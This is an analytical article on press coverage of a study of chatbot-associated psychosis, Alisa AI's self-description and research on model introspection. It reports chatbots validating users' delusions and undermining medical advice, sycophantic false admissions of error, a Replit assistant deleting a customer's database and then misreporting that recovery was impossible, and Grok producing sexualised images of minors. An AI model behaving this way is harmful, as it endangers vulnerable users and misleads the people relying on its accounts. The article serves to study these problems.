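### Does OpenAI's figure confirm the study's?

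According to Kommersant, the estimate of 0.013% "echoes" a statement by OpenAI that about 0.01% of users' messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. This comparison comes from the study itself, in which Bergson and colleagues write that their estimate "converges with" OpenAI's evidence and do not warn against comparing the two. But OpenAI published two figures, and the Vanderbilt team quote both, while Kommersant reported only the one that appears to match.

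OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, a post of 27 October 2025 about changes to ChatGPT's default model, estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.01% of messages and among 0.07% of users active in a given week. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people a week, according to *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*, a news item on an Australian psychology website. The Vanderbilt figure looks confirmed when compared with OpenAI's share of messages, but more than five times too low when compared with its share of weekly users.

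Neither impression is justified, because the three percentages measure different things. Vanderbilt's is a share of patients over 40 months, while a share of messages depends on how much people write. If a user in a psychotic episode sends twice as many alarming messages, the share of flagged messages rises even though nobody else has fallen ill. OpenAI's own figures for users and messages differ widely. If both refer to the same week, the average flagged user sent about one-seventh as many flagged messages as the average user sent messages of any kind. For example, if the average user sent 70 messages that week, the average flagged user sent about ten flagged messages.

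The numerators also differ, because OpenAI's includes people whom ChatGPT had not made worse. A proper comparison would need a figure that nobody has published, such as the share of ChatGPT users whose psychosis worsened because they used it over the same 40 months.

OpenAI also called its estimates an initial analysis that might "change materially". It explains in a footnote that a system for detecting something rare has to tolerate false alarms. Suppose one message in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector catches all of them but also flags one in 1,000 harmless messages. Out of a million messages, it would flag 100 correctly and about 1,000 by mistake. OpenAI does not give its detector's real error rate or explain how far it corrected for such mistakes. Agreement between 0.013% and 0.01% would therefore mean little even if the units were the same.

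### How did other outlets tell it?

Psychiatric News, a publication of the American Psychiatric Association, reported the study on the day it came out. Its article opens by calling AI-induced psychosis "rare overall" and then turns to first episodes. "Induced" is stronger than the study supports, though a few lines later the article defines the condition as psychosis "linked with" chatbot use. It leaves out the neutral users and compares the AI psychosis group only with the patients who had AI-themed delusions. Like Kommersant, it omits the Danish study from its account of the earlier evidence.

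Its headline, "AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode", has a subtler fault. The researchers found that first episodes were common among patients with AI psychosis. To learn how common AI psychosis is among first-episode patients, they would have had to count everyone Vanderbilt treated for a first episode in those 40 months. The 17 first-episode patients they identified with AI psychosis would be 3.4% of the total if there were 500 such patients, but 0.34% if there were 5,000. Bergson and colleagues use much the same wording as the headline in their discussion, and it is true within their sample, where 17 of the 28 first-episode patients had AI psychosis, against 11 of the other 45. But those 73 people were in the sample only because their notes mentioned AI.

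Lishchuk's headline in N + 1, that patients with AI psychosis were most often experiencing psychosis for the first time, states the relation in the right direction. His opening paragraph reports the first-episode finding and the amplifier role, then adds that such cases are a small share of the total but have become noticeably more frequent. Apart from minor errors about the four roles, his account is the fuller and more exact of the two Russian accounts.

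Kommersant's lead doesn't mention that AI psychosis is rare, and the figure of 0.013% appears only later, in a list. Two other articles about the study mention rarity at the start. Dolan's headline for PsyPost on 23 October includes "Rare but real", which is close to the phrase in the preprint's abstract, "an infrequent but real phenomenon". He leads with an association between chatbots and worsening symptoms in "a small fraction of mental health patients", and in the headline he says only that first-episode patients "may be" the most vulnerable. Liu's article, which reached the Chinese portal Sina on 29 October, also starts with rarity and the worsening of symptoms in susceptible people. Liu describes the earlier evidence as case reports, simulated dialogues and preliminary observational studies, a description that could include the Danish work.

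The outlets differ most in how they report the study's limits. Bergson and colleagues name three: ascertainment bias (some cases are more likely than others to be identified), the use of a single medical centre, and a rating system that had not been clinically validated. Psychiatric News reports the last two but omits ascertainment bias, the limit most relevant to its own phrase "rare overall", because cases that clinicians didn't record make the condition look rarer than it is. Lishchuk and Liu mention none of the three, though Liu does tell readers that the study does not claim that chatbots cause psychosis. Kommersant's news summary includes no limits, and neither does its sidebar, although the sidebar is entirely about how the researchers conducted the study.

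## Can a chatbot make a healthy person psychotic?

Kommersant's main article contains two claims that seem to contradict each other. Kommersant reports that in three of the 28 cases, the chatbot triggered symptoms in a "previously healthy person". A few paragraphs later, the RUDN psychiatrist Roman Suleimanov says a neural network cannot turn a healthy person into a paranoiac from nothing. The newspaper doesn't address the apparent contradiction. Whether the claims conflict depends on what "healthy" means, which psychiatrists who study these cases have trouble agreeing on.

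### Suleimanov's position

Kommersant introduces Suleimanov with some irony, as a man who "hastened to reassure technophobes". But Suleimanov, a practising psychiatrist, also finds "colossal clinical defects" in today's language models, especially the free versions, and thinks they harm people who are already vulnerable.

He starts with the illusion of a living presence, which he attributes to the humanlike voice and the instant replies. John Torous, the psychiatrist who helped devise the four roles used at Vanderbilt, has a similar worry. He told Harvard that patients have long believed the television was talking to them, and that a doctor can argue convincingly that it isn't, since television is a one-way medium, whereas a chatbot does answer. Torous lists very long conversations (thousands of messages), a belief that the chatbot is sentient, and perhaps the use of voice as risk factors,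 because they often appear in public reports of harm.

Suleimanov's next reason is that vulnerable people build a chatbot's invented facts into their delusions. If someone suspects they are under surveillance and the chatbot makes up a name for the surveillance programme, that name looks like evidence. He calls the result an "induced delusion", a term psychiatrists normally use for a belief that one person takes over from another, once known as *folie à deux*. In the classic form, the second person has no psychotic illness of their own, and the belief often fades once the two separate. If Suleimanov means the term in that sense, it fits poorly with his reassurance, because the person who takes over the delusion is the healthier of the two. He could reply that such people are usually isolated or dependent on the other person, which also makes them vulnerable.

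His last reason is that chatbots break the rule of therapeutic neutrality, under which a clinician neither argues with a delusion nor goes along with it. If a patient says that his neighbours are sending him signals, a psychiatrist who insists that this is impossible will probably lose his trust without changing his mind, while one who asks him to write the signals down is going along with the delusion. A neutral psychiatrist would talk with him about his fear and lost sleep, and not about the signals. Julia Sheffield of the Vanderbilt team recommends a similar approach in Psychiatric News, suggesting that validating patients' experiences may help them turn to clinicians and family rather than AI. A chatbot that agrees with everything validates the delusion as well as the distress.

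His remark about free versions has some support. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* summarises a test of three versions of ChatGPT in which GPT-5 did better than the free product, though all three often responded badly. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5, so the result is weak evidence of how large the gap is today.

These reasons explain how a chatbot might harm a vulnerable person, but not why a healthy one would be safe. Anybody can be taken in by a warm voice or an invented fact, so the reassurance must rest on something else, presumably the general psychiatric view that psychosis requires a predisposition.

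### Cause, trigger, aggravation or symptom?

Suleimanov denies only that chatbots cause psychosis in people with no predisposition. He could be right even if chatbots trigger psychosis in predisposed people or make it worse once it has begun. The illness could also cause the chatbot use. The easiest way to distinguish these possibilities is to ask what would have happened to the same person without a chatbot.

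| If the chatbot… | …then without it, the person would have |
|---|---|
| causes psychosis in anyone | stayed well, with no special risk of falling ill |
| triggers it in someone predisposed | stayed well for longer, perhaps for good |
| worsens it once it has begun | fallen ill anyway, but less badly |
| is used heavily because of the illness | fallen ill just the same |

Stephan Taylor, who chairs the psychiatry department at Michigan Medicine, says that in people with an underlying vulnerability, psychosis often starts after a particular event, such as trying a strong drug for the first time, a break-up or a bereavement. That doesn't mean break-ups cause psychosis in people generally. Olisaeloka and colleagues propose a similar mechanism for chatbots, in which the user's existing vulnerabilities interact with the chatbot's flattery and false statements, but they call it provisional.

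Karthik Sarma, a psychiatry resident and computational health scientist at the University of California, San Francisco, describes a "chicken and egg" problem. He told UCSF about a patient who takes a lot of showers when becoming manic. The showers are a symptom, and no one would treat the mania by turning off the water. Heavy chatbot use could likewise be an early sign of psychosis. It could also bring on an illness in someone not otherwise predisposed to it, or make people who were "always going to get sick" fall ill sooner or more severely.

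Sarma listed these as theoretical possibilities and did not rank them. He is more definite in *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* (UCSF Magazine, autumn 2026), where he thinks a chatbot is unlikely to trigger psychosis or mania in someone without any risk factors or underlying vulnerability, "but we don't know for sure". Suleimanov holds nearly the same view, but with certainty. Sarma prefers the term "AI-associated psychosis" because "AI psychosis" implies that AI is a direct cause.

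The order of events can sometimes rule out a chatbot as the cause. If a patient's first messages to the chatbot already mention the neighbours' signals, the chatbot did not start the delusion. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a "mission". Doctors diagnosed a first episode of psychosis and prescribed an antipsychotic. Six weeks later he had improved little, and he had gone from a few hours of gaming and social media to spending most evenings alone with an AI. This increase came after the diagnosis, so it cannot have caused the illness. It could have been a symptom or could have been slowing his recovery, and the order of events fits either explanation.

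The order of events can't distinguish a cause from a trigger, because chatbot use comes before the psychosis in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers would have to record people's vulnerabilities in advance and then follow heavy and light users over time. If chatbots can make anyone psychotic, heavy users with no known vulnerability should fall ill more often than light users with none, whereas if chatbots are only triggers, that difference should appear only among vulnerable people. The study would have to be very large. If 30 in 100,000 people have a first episode each year, following 10,000 heavy users for a year would yield about three cases, too few for a useful comparison with light users.

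National figures on first psychotic episodes could show whether chatbots cause new illness or only hasten illness that was already coming. If they only hasten it, the number of first episodes should rise for a while and then fall back, because each person can have only one. If they cause new illness, the number should stay up.

The claim that chatbots worsen existing psychosis is the easiest to test by experiment. Researchers could randomly assign patients already in treatment to limited chatbot use, or to a more cautious chatbot, and compare relapses, whereas no ethics committee would let them try to make healthy volunteers psychotic. So far the evidence consists mostly of case reports, and the review *The Parallel Consultation* concludes that this evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause psychosis or even worsen it. Its conclusion is more cautious than that of Suleimanov, who assumes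 that they do worsen it.

Chatbots are a reason for concern even without proof that they can make a healthy person psychotic. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose psychosis has another explanation, drug use. In the excerpts it examines, the chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice. That could do harm, because a patient who is talked out of treatment will probably stay ill longer.

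The chat-log study that Sarma is leading should help establish the order of events. Because it recruits patients, it will not show how many people have equally long and strange conversations and stay well. His group is also developing a questionnaire on problematic use, which covers, for example, whether someone prefers the chatbot's company to that of family and friends and how often they believe it over a human expert. Researchers could use a similar questionnaire in a study of the general population, where hours of use alone would not distinguish a programmer at work from someone in a fake romance.

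### The UCSF case

The best-documented case of a first psychosis during chatbot use comes from Sarma's hospital. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes "Ms. A", a 26-year-old medical professional who had never been psychotic or manic. She understood how language models function and had worked with them, though not with chatbots.

She began using GPT-4o after a "36-hour sleep deficit" on call. She asked it some mundane questions, but she also tried to learn whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years before, had made a digital copy of himself for her to find. During another sleepless night she pressed the chatbot to "unlock" information about him and encouraged it to use "magical realism energy". It warned her that it could never replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible, but it also gave her a long list of his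 "digital footprints" and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life". As her conviction grew, the chatbot wrote: "You’re not crazy. You’re not stuck. You’re at the edge of something."

A few hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and disorganised. She believed that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother. Doctors paused her stimulant, tapered her antidepressant and tried three antipsychotics. Her delusions cleared completely on the third, cariprazine. She went home after seven days with a diagnosis of unspecified psychosis, with bipolar disorder still to be ruled out.

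Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the cariprazine and restarted the other two drugs. She went back to ChatGPT, named it "Alfred" after Batman's butler and told it to give her therapy. By then it ran on GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Three months after her discharge, having lost sleep because of air travel, she again believed she was in contact with her brother, and she also believed ChatGPT was "phishing" her and taking over her phone. She spent three days in hospital and recovered on cariprazine.

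Ms. A had no history of psychosis, but she had several other risk factors. Her records listed depression, generalised anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), for which she took the stimulant methylphenidate. She had barely slept before either episode, and she said she had long been prone to "magical thinking". Pierre and colleagues think her illness was either a brief psychotic disorder or a manic psychosis fuelled by lack of sleep and overactivity. A psychiatrist could have offered much the same explanation if she had stayed up those nights doing something that didn't involve a chatbot.

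Still, the chat logs show that the chatbot contributed to Ms. A's delusions. Pierre and colleagues contrast the chatbot with a television that a patient believes is sending messages, and conclude that it "clearly played a facilitating or mediating role" in how the delusions formed. They could judge this because they had read the conversations, which the Vanderbilt raters had not. The logs are weaker evidence against Suleimanov than they may seem, because the chatbot did not create the delusion from nothing. Ms. A supplied the idea of a hidden brother and asked for the magical tone.

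Pierre and colleagues think the relapse may be evidence against the chatbot as a cause, since the second set of delusions arose largely without its encouragement. But the relapse is a poor test, because by then Ms. A was off her antipsychotic and back on her stimulant, and she already had a delusion to return to. A belief that first took a night of encouragement may return with far less, so the relapse does not rule out that the chatbot contributed to the first episode.

 

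One case can show that something happens, but not how often it happens or what would have happened without the chatbot. At an illustrative rate of 30 first episodes of psychosis per 100,000 people a year, about 300 in a million heavy users would fall ill every year even if chatbots were harmless, and some of them would have chat logs like Ms. A's.

### Why has there been no wave of patients?

Torous, who treats psychosis at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, expected a wave of patients when he began reading about AI psychosis in the news, but it never came. He told Harvard that colleagues generally aren't seeing people arrive at hospital and blame AI, and that he is comfortable calling cases with AI as the catalyst "very rare". He cautions that press reports may leave out medical context such as a family history of schizophrenia.

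The Vanderbilt clinicians, by contrast, had noticed a rise in AI-related delusions, but the two impressions can be reconciled because such cases were rare. Twenty-eight cases in 40 months is fewer than one a month across a large medical centre, and the three catalyst cases come to about one a year. A psychiatrist in Boston could have worked through the same period without seeing any.

The lack of a wave of new psychosis cases is good evidence against a large effect, but much weaker evidence against a modest one. If a clinic normally takes on 60 first-episode patients a year and chatbots added ten, the increase would be hard to tell from ordinary variation, yet the same increase across a whole country would mean a great many people. Most of these patients also wouldn't say that AI had caused their illness, because someone who believes a chatbot has revealed a secret mission thinks of it as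 a source of truth.

Torous also points out that people in apparent catalyst cases often stay up all night and withdraw from others, which can push someone with a genetic predisposition into psychosis. If lost sleep causes most of the harm, a chatbot that never endorsed a delusion could still be dangerous to someone who stays up all night using it.

### How healthy were the three catalyst patients?

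Lishchuk and Kommersant describe a catalyst as something that sets off symptoms in a previously healthy person. Torous's definition requires only that the person had no previous history of *psychotic* illness, so Ms. A would meet it despite her depression, anxiety and ADHD. Later in the same interview he gives a stricter version, in which the person "was not likely to develop the illness". Only such a case would contradict Suleimanov, and medical records are seldom enough to identify one.

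When a patient is new to the hospital, the history in the notes is only what the patient and perhaps a relative said during the crisis. An acutely psychotic person can't reliably describe their own past, and parents may not know that their child uses cannabis. Pierre and colleagues list other factors that doctors can miss without a careful history, including undiagnosed mild mood or psychotic disorders, recent trauma, and beliefs about the paranormal. The notes usually don't include the patient's chatbot conversations either. According to *The Parallel Consultation*, some patients tell their doctors that they use a chatbot but not what they have told it.

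The distinction between catalyst and amplifier is also unclear. Only ten of the 28 patients fell outside the amplifier category, so at least seven of the 17 first-episode patients must have been in it. Torous reserves that category for people with a documented history of psychosis or delusions, which someone in a first episode can hardly have unless the symptoms began earlier in the same episode. Those seven may differ from the three catalyst patients only because somebody noticed and recorded their early symptoms.

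In the three cases, or about one patient in 72,000, raters found no earlier psychosis in the notes and thought that a chatbot had set off the symptoms. Following these patients for several years would reveal more. If they went on to develop schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, the chatbot probably hastened an illness they would have developed anyway. A lasting recovery without medication would make it more likely that they would have stayed well if they had not used the chatbot.

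Suleimanov is probably right if "healthy" means free of every vulnerability, but his claim is then almost impossible to refute. Pierre and colleagues' list of possible factors includes caffeine and a willingness to suspend disbelief, and a doctor who looks hard enough will find something similar in nearly anyone who falls ill. In the everyday sense, a healthy person is someone who goes to work and has never been psychotic. Ms. A fitted that description when she first opened ChatGPT. Many people with a hidden predisposition fit it now, and they are the readers most likely to think his reassurance applies to them.

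## What did Alisa AI say about itself, and is it evidence?

Alisa AI's comment to Kommersant about itself comes to a single sentence. According to the lead of the newspaper's main article, Alisa "admitted" that it has no mechanism to keep it from playing along with a user who holds delusional beliefs.

The lead paraphrases Alisa without giving the journalist's question, the full answer, or the version of the model that produced it. "Mechanism" may be Alisa's word or the journalist's, and the paraphrase may condense a long answer that also advised the user to see a doctor. The answer also means something different if the journalist asked a leading question, such as "Is it true that nothing stops you from feeding a delusion?", rather than an open one, such as "What are your weaknesses?"

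Kommersant also attributes the claim inconsistently. The main article's description for search engines says "experts" note that chatbots can intensify delusions and have no mechanism for refusing to play along. In the lead, the claim about the missing mechanism comes only from Alisa and is only about Alisa. Suleimanov does say that chatbots play along, but that describes their behavior, which anyone can check by talking to one. Somebody at the newspaper seems to have merged the two statements, turning a chatbot's claim about itself into an expert finding about chatbots in general. The description of Kommersant's news summary lists "experts and Alisa AI" together as having commented on the risks.

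### The product answered, the company did not

Yandex has dealt with the gap between its own views and Alisa's answers before. In August 2018, users noticed that Alisa, then a simpler voice assistant, responded bluntly to the questions "Is Putin a thief?" and "Why does Putin lie?", and the opposition politician Alexei Navalny posted a video of one answer. Piter.tv's *В "Яндексе" рассказали, почему "Алиса" называла Путина вором и обманщиком* (2018) ("Yandex explained why Alisa called Putin a thief and a liar") reports that Alisa had quoted the news site Krym.Realii in one case and an article on the site Newsland in the other. Yandex's press service told the TV channel Dozhd that the company had fixed the error, which arose because the assistant "trusts too much" what it finds online. Alisa then began to dodge both questions.

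Those answers did not show that Yandex considered the president a thief. The company treated them as a malfunction and changed them within days. Likewise, in 2026 Alisa produced a sentence to the effect that it lacks safeguards, but Yandex has not told Kommersant this.

The precedent is imperfect because the technology has changed. Yandex introduced Alice AI, the current product, on 28 October 2025, according to its *Press Releases*. In 2018 a reporter could find the article that Alisa was quoting, but a language model composes new sentences, so nobody can trace the comment Kommersant published to a particular source. The 2018 episode still shows how easily a company can change an answer without changing much else. Yandex could add one instruction to make Alisa say that it does have a mechanism, without changing how it talks with delusional users.

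Yandex did not respond to the newspaper, and nobody has explained why. Sber did not reply either. Яндекс (2026) reports in its third-quarter results that drones attacked several of its data centres in October and damaged part of its infrastructure, but neither Yandex nor Kommersant connects the attacks with the unanswered request.

### How many people use Alisa, and for what?

Alisa's size explains why Kommersant wanted data from Yandex. iXBT.com's *«Алиса AI» достигла исторического максимума* (2026) ("Alisa AI reached a historic high"), which relies on Yandex's press service, puts the weekly audience at 41 million in early September, five times that of a year earlier. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At the same rate, about 29,000 Alisa users would show such signs in a given week. ChatGPT and Alisa have different users, so there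 is no particular reason to think the rate is the same, and only Yandex could supply the real number.

Outside estimates confirm that Alisa leads the Russian market, but not the size of its audience. *Yandex's AI surpassed ChatGPT and DeepSeek in popularity in Russia* (www1.ru, 2026) reports first-quarter figures from the analytics arm of the mobile operator Beeline, which gave Alisa a share of 67%, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek 29% and ChatGPT 7%. The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some people use more than one service. Beeline also found that one Russian in nine uses AI. That would be roughly 16 million people, far fewer than Yandex's 41 million. The difference may be partly due to growth between spring and autumn, and partly due to counting people more than once if they use Alisa on several devices.

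Much of this use is unrelated to users' state of mind. Education made up 14% of requests in early September, nearly three times its average share over the summer, and requests for translation rose by 48%. But Yandex has also been promoting Alisa as a companion. iXBT.com's *Обсудить планы или выговориться* (2026) ("Discuss plans or talk things out") describes a voice conversation that Yandex offered in July, in which the user can interrupt Alisa in the middle of a word. The verb *выговориться* means to get everything off one's chest. Yandex is therefore suggesting that people use Alisa when upset, and the product has the humanlike voice and instant replies that worry Suleimanov.

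In June, Yandex had added more than 30 characters to the chat, from a popular blogger to an anime heroine, according to CNews's *В чате с «Алисой AI» теперь можно общаться с ИИ-персонажами* (2026) ("You can now talk to AI characters in the chat with Alisa AI"). One can "listen and support", and another gives advice on self-development. Users can also create their own character by choosing a name and describing in detail how it should behave. The American patient Ms. A did something similar when she named ChatGPT "Alfred" and told it to be her therapist. A lonely person could presumably create a character who never doubts them, unless Yandex blocks such descriptions.

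These features make it harder to say what "Alisa" is. A question typed into the ordinary chat, one spoken aloud and one put to the anime heroine may each reach the model with different instructions attached. The model itself also changes. Yandex updated the whole Alice AI family in June, and on 16 September it issued a press release headed "Alice AI Now Decides How Much Intelligence a Task Needs". The title suggests that Alisa uses more computation on some questions than on others, so two people who typed the same words on the same day might get answers produced in different ways. At the end of October Yandex was still working to restore some features in full after the drone attacks, so the Alisa that answered Kommersant may not have been running normally.

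None of the titles in Yandex's list of press releases for 2026, which runs to 13 November, mentions mental health. This is weak evidence that Yandex has no rules on how Alisa should handle it, because companies often put such rules in user agreements or help pages, or keep them internal. Only tests can show whether Alisa has safeguards in practice.

### Where does a chatbot's description of itself come from?

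When a user asks Alisa about itself, the model generates an answer the same way it does for any other question. It does not inspect its own code or look up how Yandex trained it unless the developer has built a tool to do so.

A chatbot's answer draws on several sources. One is the text on which the developer trained the model, which includes a great deal of writing about chatbots and their faults. Another is later training, in which developers reward some styles of answer over others and may reward modesty about the product's limits. Developers also place instructions before each conversation, usually hidden from the user, which can include the product's name, its tone and a list of forbidden topics. The question and anything said earlier in the chat also affect the answer, as do search results if the chatbot searches the web. Lishchuk's article on the Vanderbilt study had been online for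 five days when Kommersant published its own, so Alisa could in principle have drawn on press coverage of AI psychosis and presented it as a description of itself.

Training text also goes out of date. In *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more"), an article for TechInsider, Vladimir Gubailovsky reports that Stanford researchers tracked the known weaknesses of language models over the years. Nearly half of the weaknesses disappeared, on average 16 months after a scientific paper first described them. The newest models hardly ever cite works that don't exist, for example. But the papers and the newspaper articles about them remain online, and developers train later models on them, so a model can describe a fault that its developer has already fixed. A description of the fault at issue here, the tendency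 to agree with the user, would still be current, because that was one of three weaknesses that had grown.

A model's sensible account of how it works may actually describe how someone else does the task. Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the internal steps by which Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of steps estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the model combined them to get 95. Asked how it had done this, the model described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which is how schoolbooks explain addition. It had learned that explanation from people, but had learned the method it used in some other way.

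The word "mechanism" in Alisa's answer could refer to several things, and a model is better placed to report on some of them than on others:

| What "mechanism" could mean | What a model has to go on |
|---|---|
| An instruction from Yandex placed before each conversation | The text itself, though other instructions may tell the model to keep it confidential |
| Training that makes agreement with delusions less likely | No record of the training, at most some trace of it in the model's habits |
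| A separate program that checks messages for signs of crisis | Nothing, unless the developer or a search result mentions it |
| An absolute guarantee against playing along | General knowledge that no current language model has one |

Alisa's statement is true on the last reading, but it would be equally true of every other chatbot, including very cautious ones. On the third reading, it could be false even if nothing in the model contradicted it. Kommersant's readers will probably take it to mean that Yandex has done nothing about the problem, which is the broadest reading and the one Alisa was least able to support.

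A chatbot can be wrong about such an absence. *Why it's a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes* (Benj Edwards, 2025) describes a case in which Replit's programming assistant deleted a customer's database. When the customer, Jason Lemkin, asked whether he could restore it, the assistant said that this was impossible and that it had destroyed every version. Lemkin tried the restore function anyway, and it worked. The assistant's answer sounded like a frank admission, but if he had believed it, he would have lost his data unnecessarily.

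### What have experiments found about self-knowledge?

It would go too far to say that a model's statements about itself are always empty. Researchers have tested the matter, with mixed results.

Any such test has to separate self-knowledge from general knowledge, which is difficult. A model that correctly reports finding a sentence ungrammatical may be drawing only on general knowledge of grammar. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) addressed this problem by comparing 21 openly available models with one another. They measured how probable each model rated various sentences, which reveals its preferences without asking, and then asked the models about the same sentences. If a model had special access to itself, its answers should match its own measured preferences better than they match a very similar model's. The researchers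 found no such advantage.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) reported a more favourable result. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, recorded the pattern of a model's internal activity that went with a particular concept, such as text in capital letters, and added that pattern while the model was handling an unrelated conversation. He told the model that this might happen and asked whether it noticed anything. The best performer, Claude Opus 4.1, noticed the addition and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the most favourable strength and location. The concept appeared nowhere in the conversation, so the model could not have picked it up by reading. At least that model therefore has some access to its internal states, but the access is unreliable even under favourable conditions.

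The experiment closest to Alisa's case is about models' habits. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao, Soto and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of a behaviour without describing that behaviour in words. They trained one model to choose the riskier option in economic decisions. When they then asked about its attitude to risk, it described itself as a risk-taker. They trained another to write code with security holes, and it produced the sentence "The code I write is insecure."

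This is the best argument for taking Alisa's comment seriously. A model can pick up a habit of playing along with users in training, just as it can pick up a tendency to take risks. If Alisa has that habit, it may have partly shaped the answer. But Betley and colleagues knew their models' habits because they had trained the models to have them, and they could compare models trained in opposite directions. Kommersant had one answer from one model and no independent knowledge of its habits. A chatbot that had learned to indulge delusions might well have generated the sentence, but so might one that had only learned from thousands of articles that chatbots do this. Alisa's statement was also about a missing mechanism, which is harder for a model to report than a habit. A model that can describe how it tends to behave may still be unable to describe what Yandex built to restrain it.

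Models have improved a great deal since these experiments, and newer ones may do better. None of the researchers tested Alisa.

### Could the admission itself be sycophancy?

Alisa's admission is weaker evidence than a person's would be. People have good reason to believe confessions, since someone who admits a fault usually suffers for it and is unlikely to admit it unless it is true. A Yandex spokesperson who told a national newspaper that the company's chatbot had nothing to stop it from feeding delusions would risk their job, so readers could draw conclusions from the admission. Alisa faces no such consequences, and for a chatbot trained to please, agreeing with a critical questioner may be the easiest answer.

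Sharma, Tong, Korbak and colleagues (2023) measured this tendency in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They asked chatbots factual questions and, after a correct answer, replied that they did not think it was right and asked whether the chatbot was sure. Claude 1.3, an early model from Anthropic, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions. That model is long obsolete and its result is weak evidence about Alisa, but it shows that a chatbot can admit to a mistake it has not made nearly every time somebody suggests one.

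Yandex has a strong motive to train Alisa to speak well of its products. If it has done so, and the training covers this topic, an unflattering answer might be more credible. But Yandex may not have anticipated the question. Few companies can foresee every awkward one, and in 2018 Yandex intervened only after embarrassing answers about the president had spread online.

The simplest check is to ask the same model a leading question and then its opposite, each in a new chat. Suppose a journalist first asks, "Is it true that nothing would stop you from playing along with a delusional user?" A sycophantic model answers yes, explains that it aims to support the user, and adds that it unfortunately has no dedicated mechanism. The journalist then asks, "Is it true that you have safeguards against playing along with a delusional user?" The model again answers yes, and explains that it avoids reinforcing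 false beliefs and recommends professional help. Either answer is fluent and specific enough for a newspaper to quote, but they can't both be right as most readers would understand them.

Something very similar happened with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, after it generated sexualised images of minors. *No, Grok can't really "apologize" for posting non-consensual sexual images* (Kyle Orland, 2026) describes how one user asked Grok for a heartfelt apology and another asked for a defiant refusal to apologise. Grok wrote both, and news organisations reported the apology as though it expressed remorse.

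One pair of questions is not enough, because chatbots choose their words partly at random and can answer the same question differently each time. A newspaper could put each wording, and a neutral one, to Alisa 20 times and count how often the answer is that Alisa has no mechanism. The invented numbers below show how two chatbots might respond.

| Question, asked in 20 new chats | Chatbot that follows the wording | Chatbot with a stable answer |
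|---|---|---|
| "Is it true that nothing stops you from supporting a delusion?" | 18 | 17 |
| "How do you respond to a user with delusional beliefs, and why?" | 8 | 16 |
| "Is it true that you have safeguards against supporting delusions?" | 1 | 15 |

A journalist who asked only the question in the top row would get the admission from either chatbot and could not tell them apart. The answers in the other two rows show that the first chatbot was mostly repeating what the question suggested.

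An admission's value as evidence depends on how often a chatbot with good safeguards would also make it. Suppose that, under hostile questioning, a chatbot without safeguards makes the admission 90% of the time and one with safeguards makes it 80% of the time. A reader who initially thought the two equally likely should then raise the chance that Alisa has no safeguards from 50% to 53%, which is hardly enough to justify mentioning the admission in a lead. If neutral questions changed those rates to 70% and 20%, the same admission would raise the chance to 78%. Nobody knows the real rates for Alisa, and the lead does not give the question's wording, which would help a reader estimate them.

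Twenty matching answers from one model are not independent evidence, because they all come from the same training and the same hidden instructions. If Yandex had trained Alisa on an outdated article, Alisa would repeat the outdated claim every time. A tester would also need a fresh account. iXBT.com lists personalisation among Alisa's new features, so a journalist's earlier conversations about AI psychosis might influence its answers.

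It is better still to observe how the chatbot behaves instead of asking it about itself. Two months before Kommersant's article, the newspaper Izvestia did this for *Доверяй, но проверяй* (Kurbanova, 2026) ("Trust, but verify"), testing how ChatGPT and Claude responded to anxiety and to signs of mental disorder. A journalist could do the same with Alisa in an afternoon, by writing as a user who believes that the neighbours are sending signals and checking whether the replies encourage the belief. A few such conversations would not show how Alisa behaves with millions of people, or after weeks of talking to one of them, but unlike Alisa's opinion of itself, they would be observations of its behaviour.

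### Is there a case for printing such answers?

Alisa's answers about itself are worth reporting even if they are untrue, because they show what a product with tens of millions of users tells people. Some of those users will ask whether they can rely on it, perhaps while in distress, and the reply may affect whether they call a friend or keep typing. So it matters whether Alisa tells them it can be trusted to contradict a delusion. A newspaper can print the answer without vouching for it, much as it might print the wording on a medicine label.

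Printing Alisa's comment can also put pressure on Yandex to respond. In 2018 the company explained itself after Alisa's answers became news. Kommersant had asked for data and received none, and putting the chatbot's unflattering sentence in the lead was perhaps the strongest way it had left to press for an answer. The sentence could also prompt someone with better access to run a proper test. In September Yandex released the language model behind its search engine's AI answers as open source, so outsiders can now examine at least one of the company's models, though it may not be the one that answered Kommersant.

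The problem is the newspaper's word "admitted", which implies that Alisa already knew the fact and had been withholding it. The word also presents the chatbot as someone with a conscience. This could encourage the belief that chatbots are sentient, which worries Torous. A reader who already suspects that Alisa is hiding something from the public would find that suspicion confirmed in a respectable newspaper.

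Kommersant could have avoided this with a few more words. It could have given the question it asked Alisa AI and the date, reported that Alisa AI generated the reply that it had no such mechanism, and added that Yandex did not respond to a request for data. Readers could then have entered the same question and compared the answers.

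## Why do chatbots go along with delusions, and what can stop them?

Alisa AI described a fault to Kommersant that researchers have documented in many other chatbots. Chatbots agree with delusional users for much the same reasons they agree with everyone else. People reward agreement during training, and in a long conversation, most of the text the model has to continue comes from the user's story.

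### How does a chatbot learn to agree?

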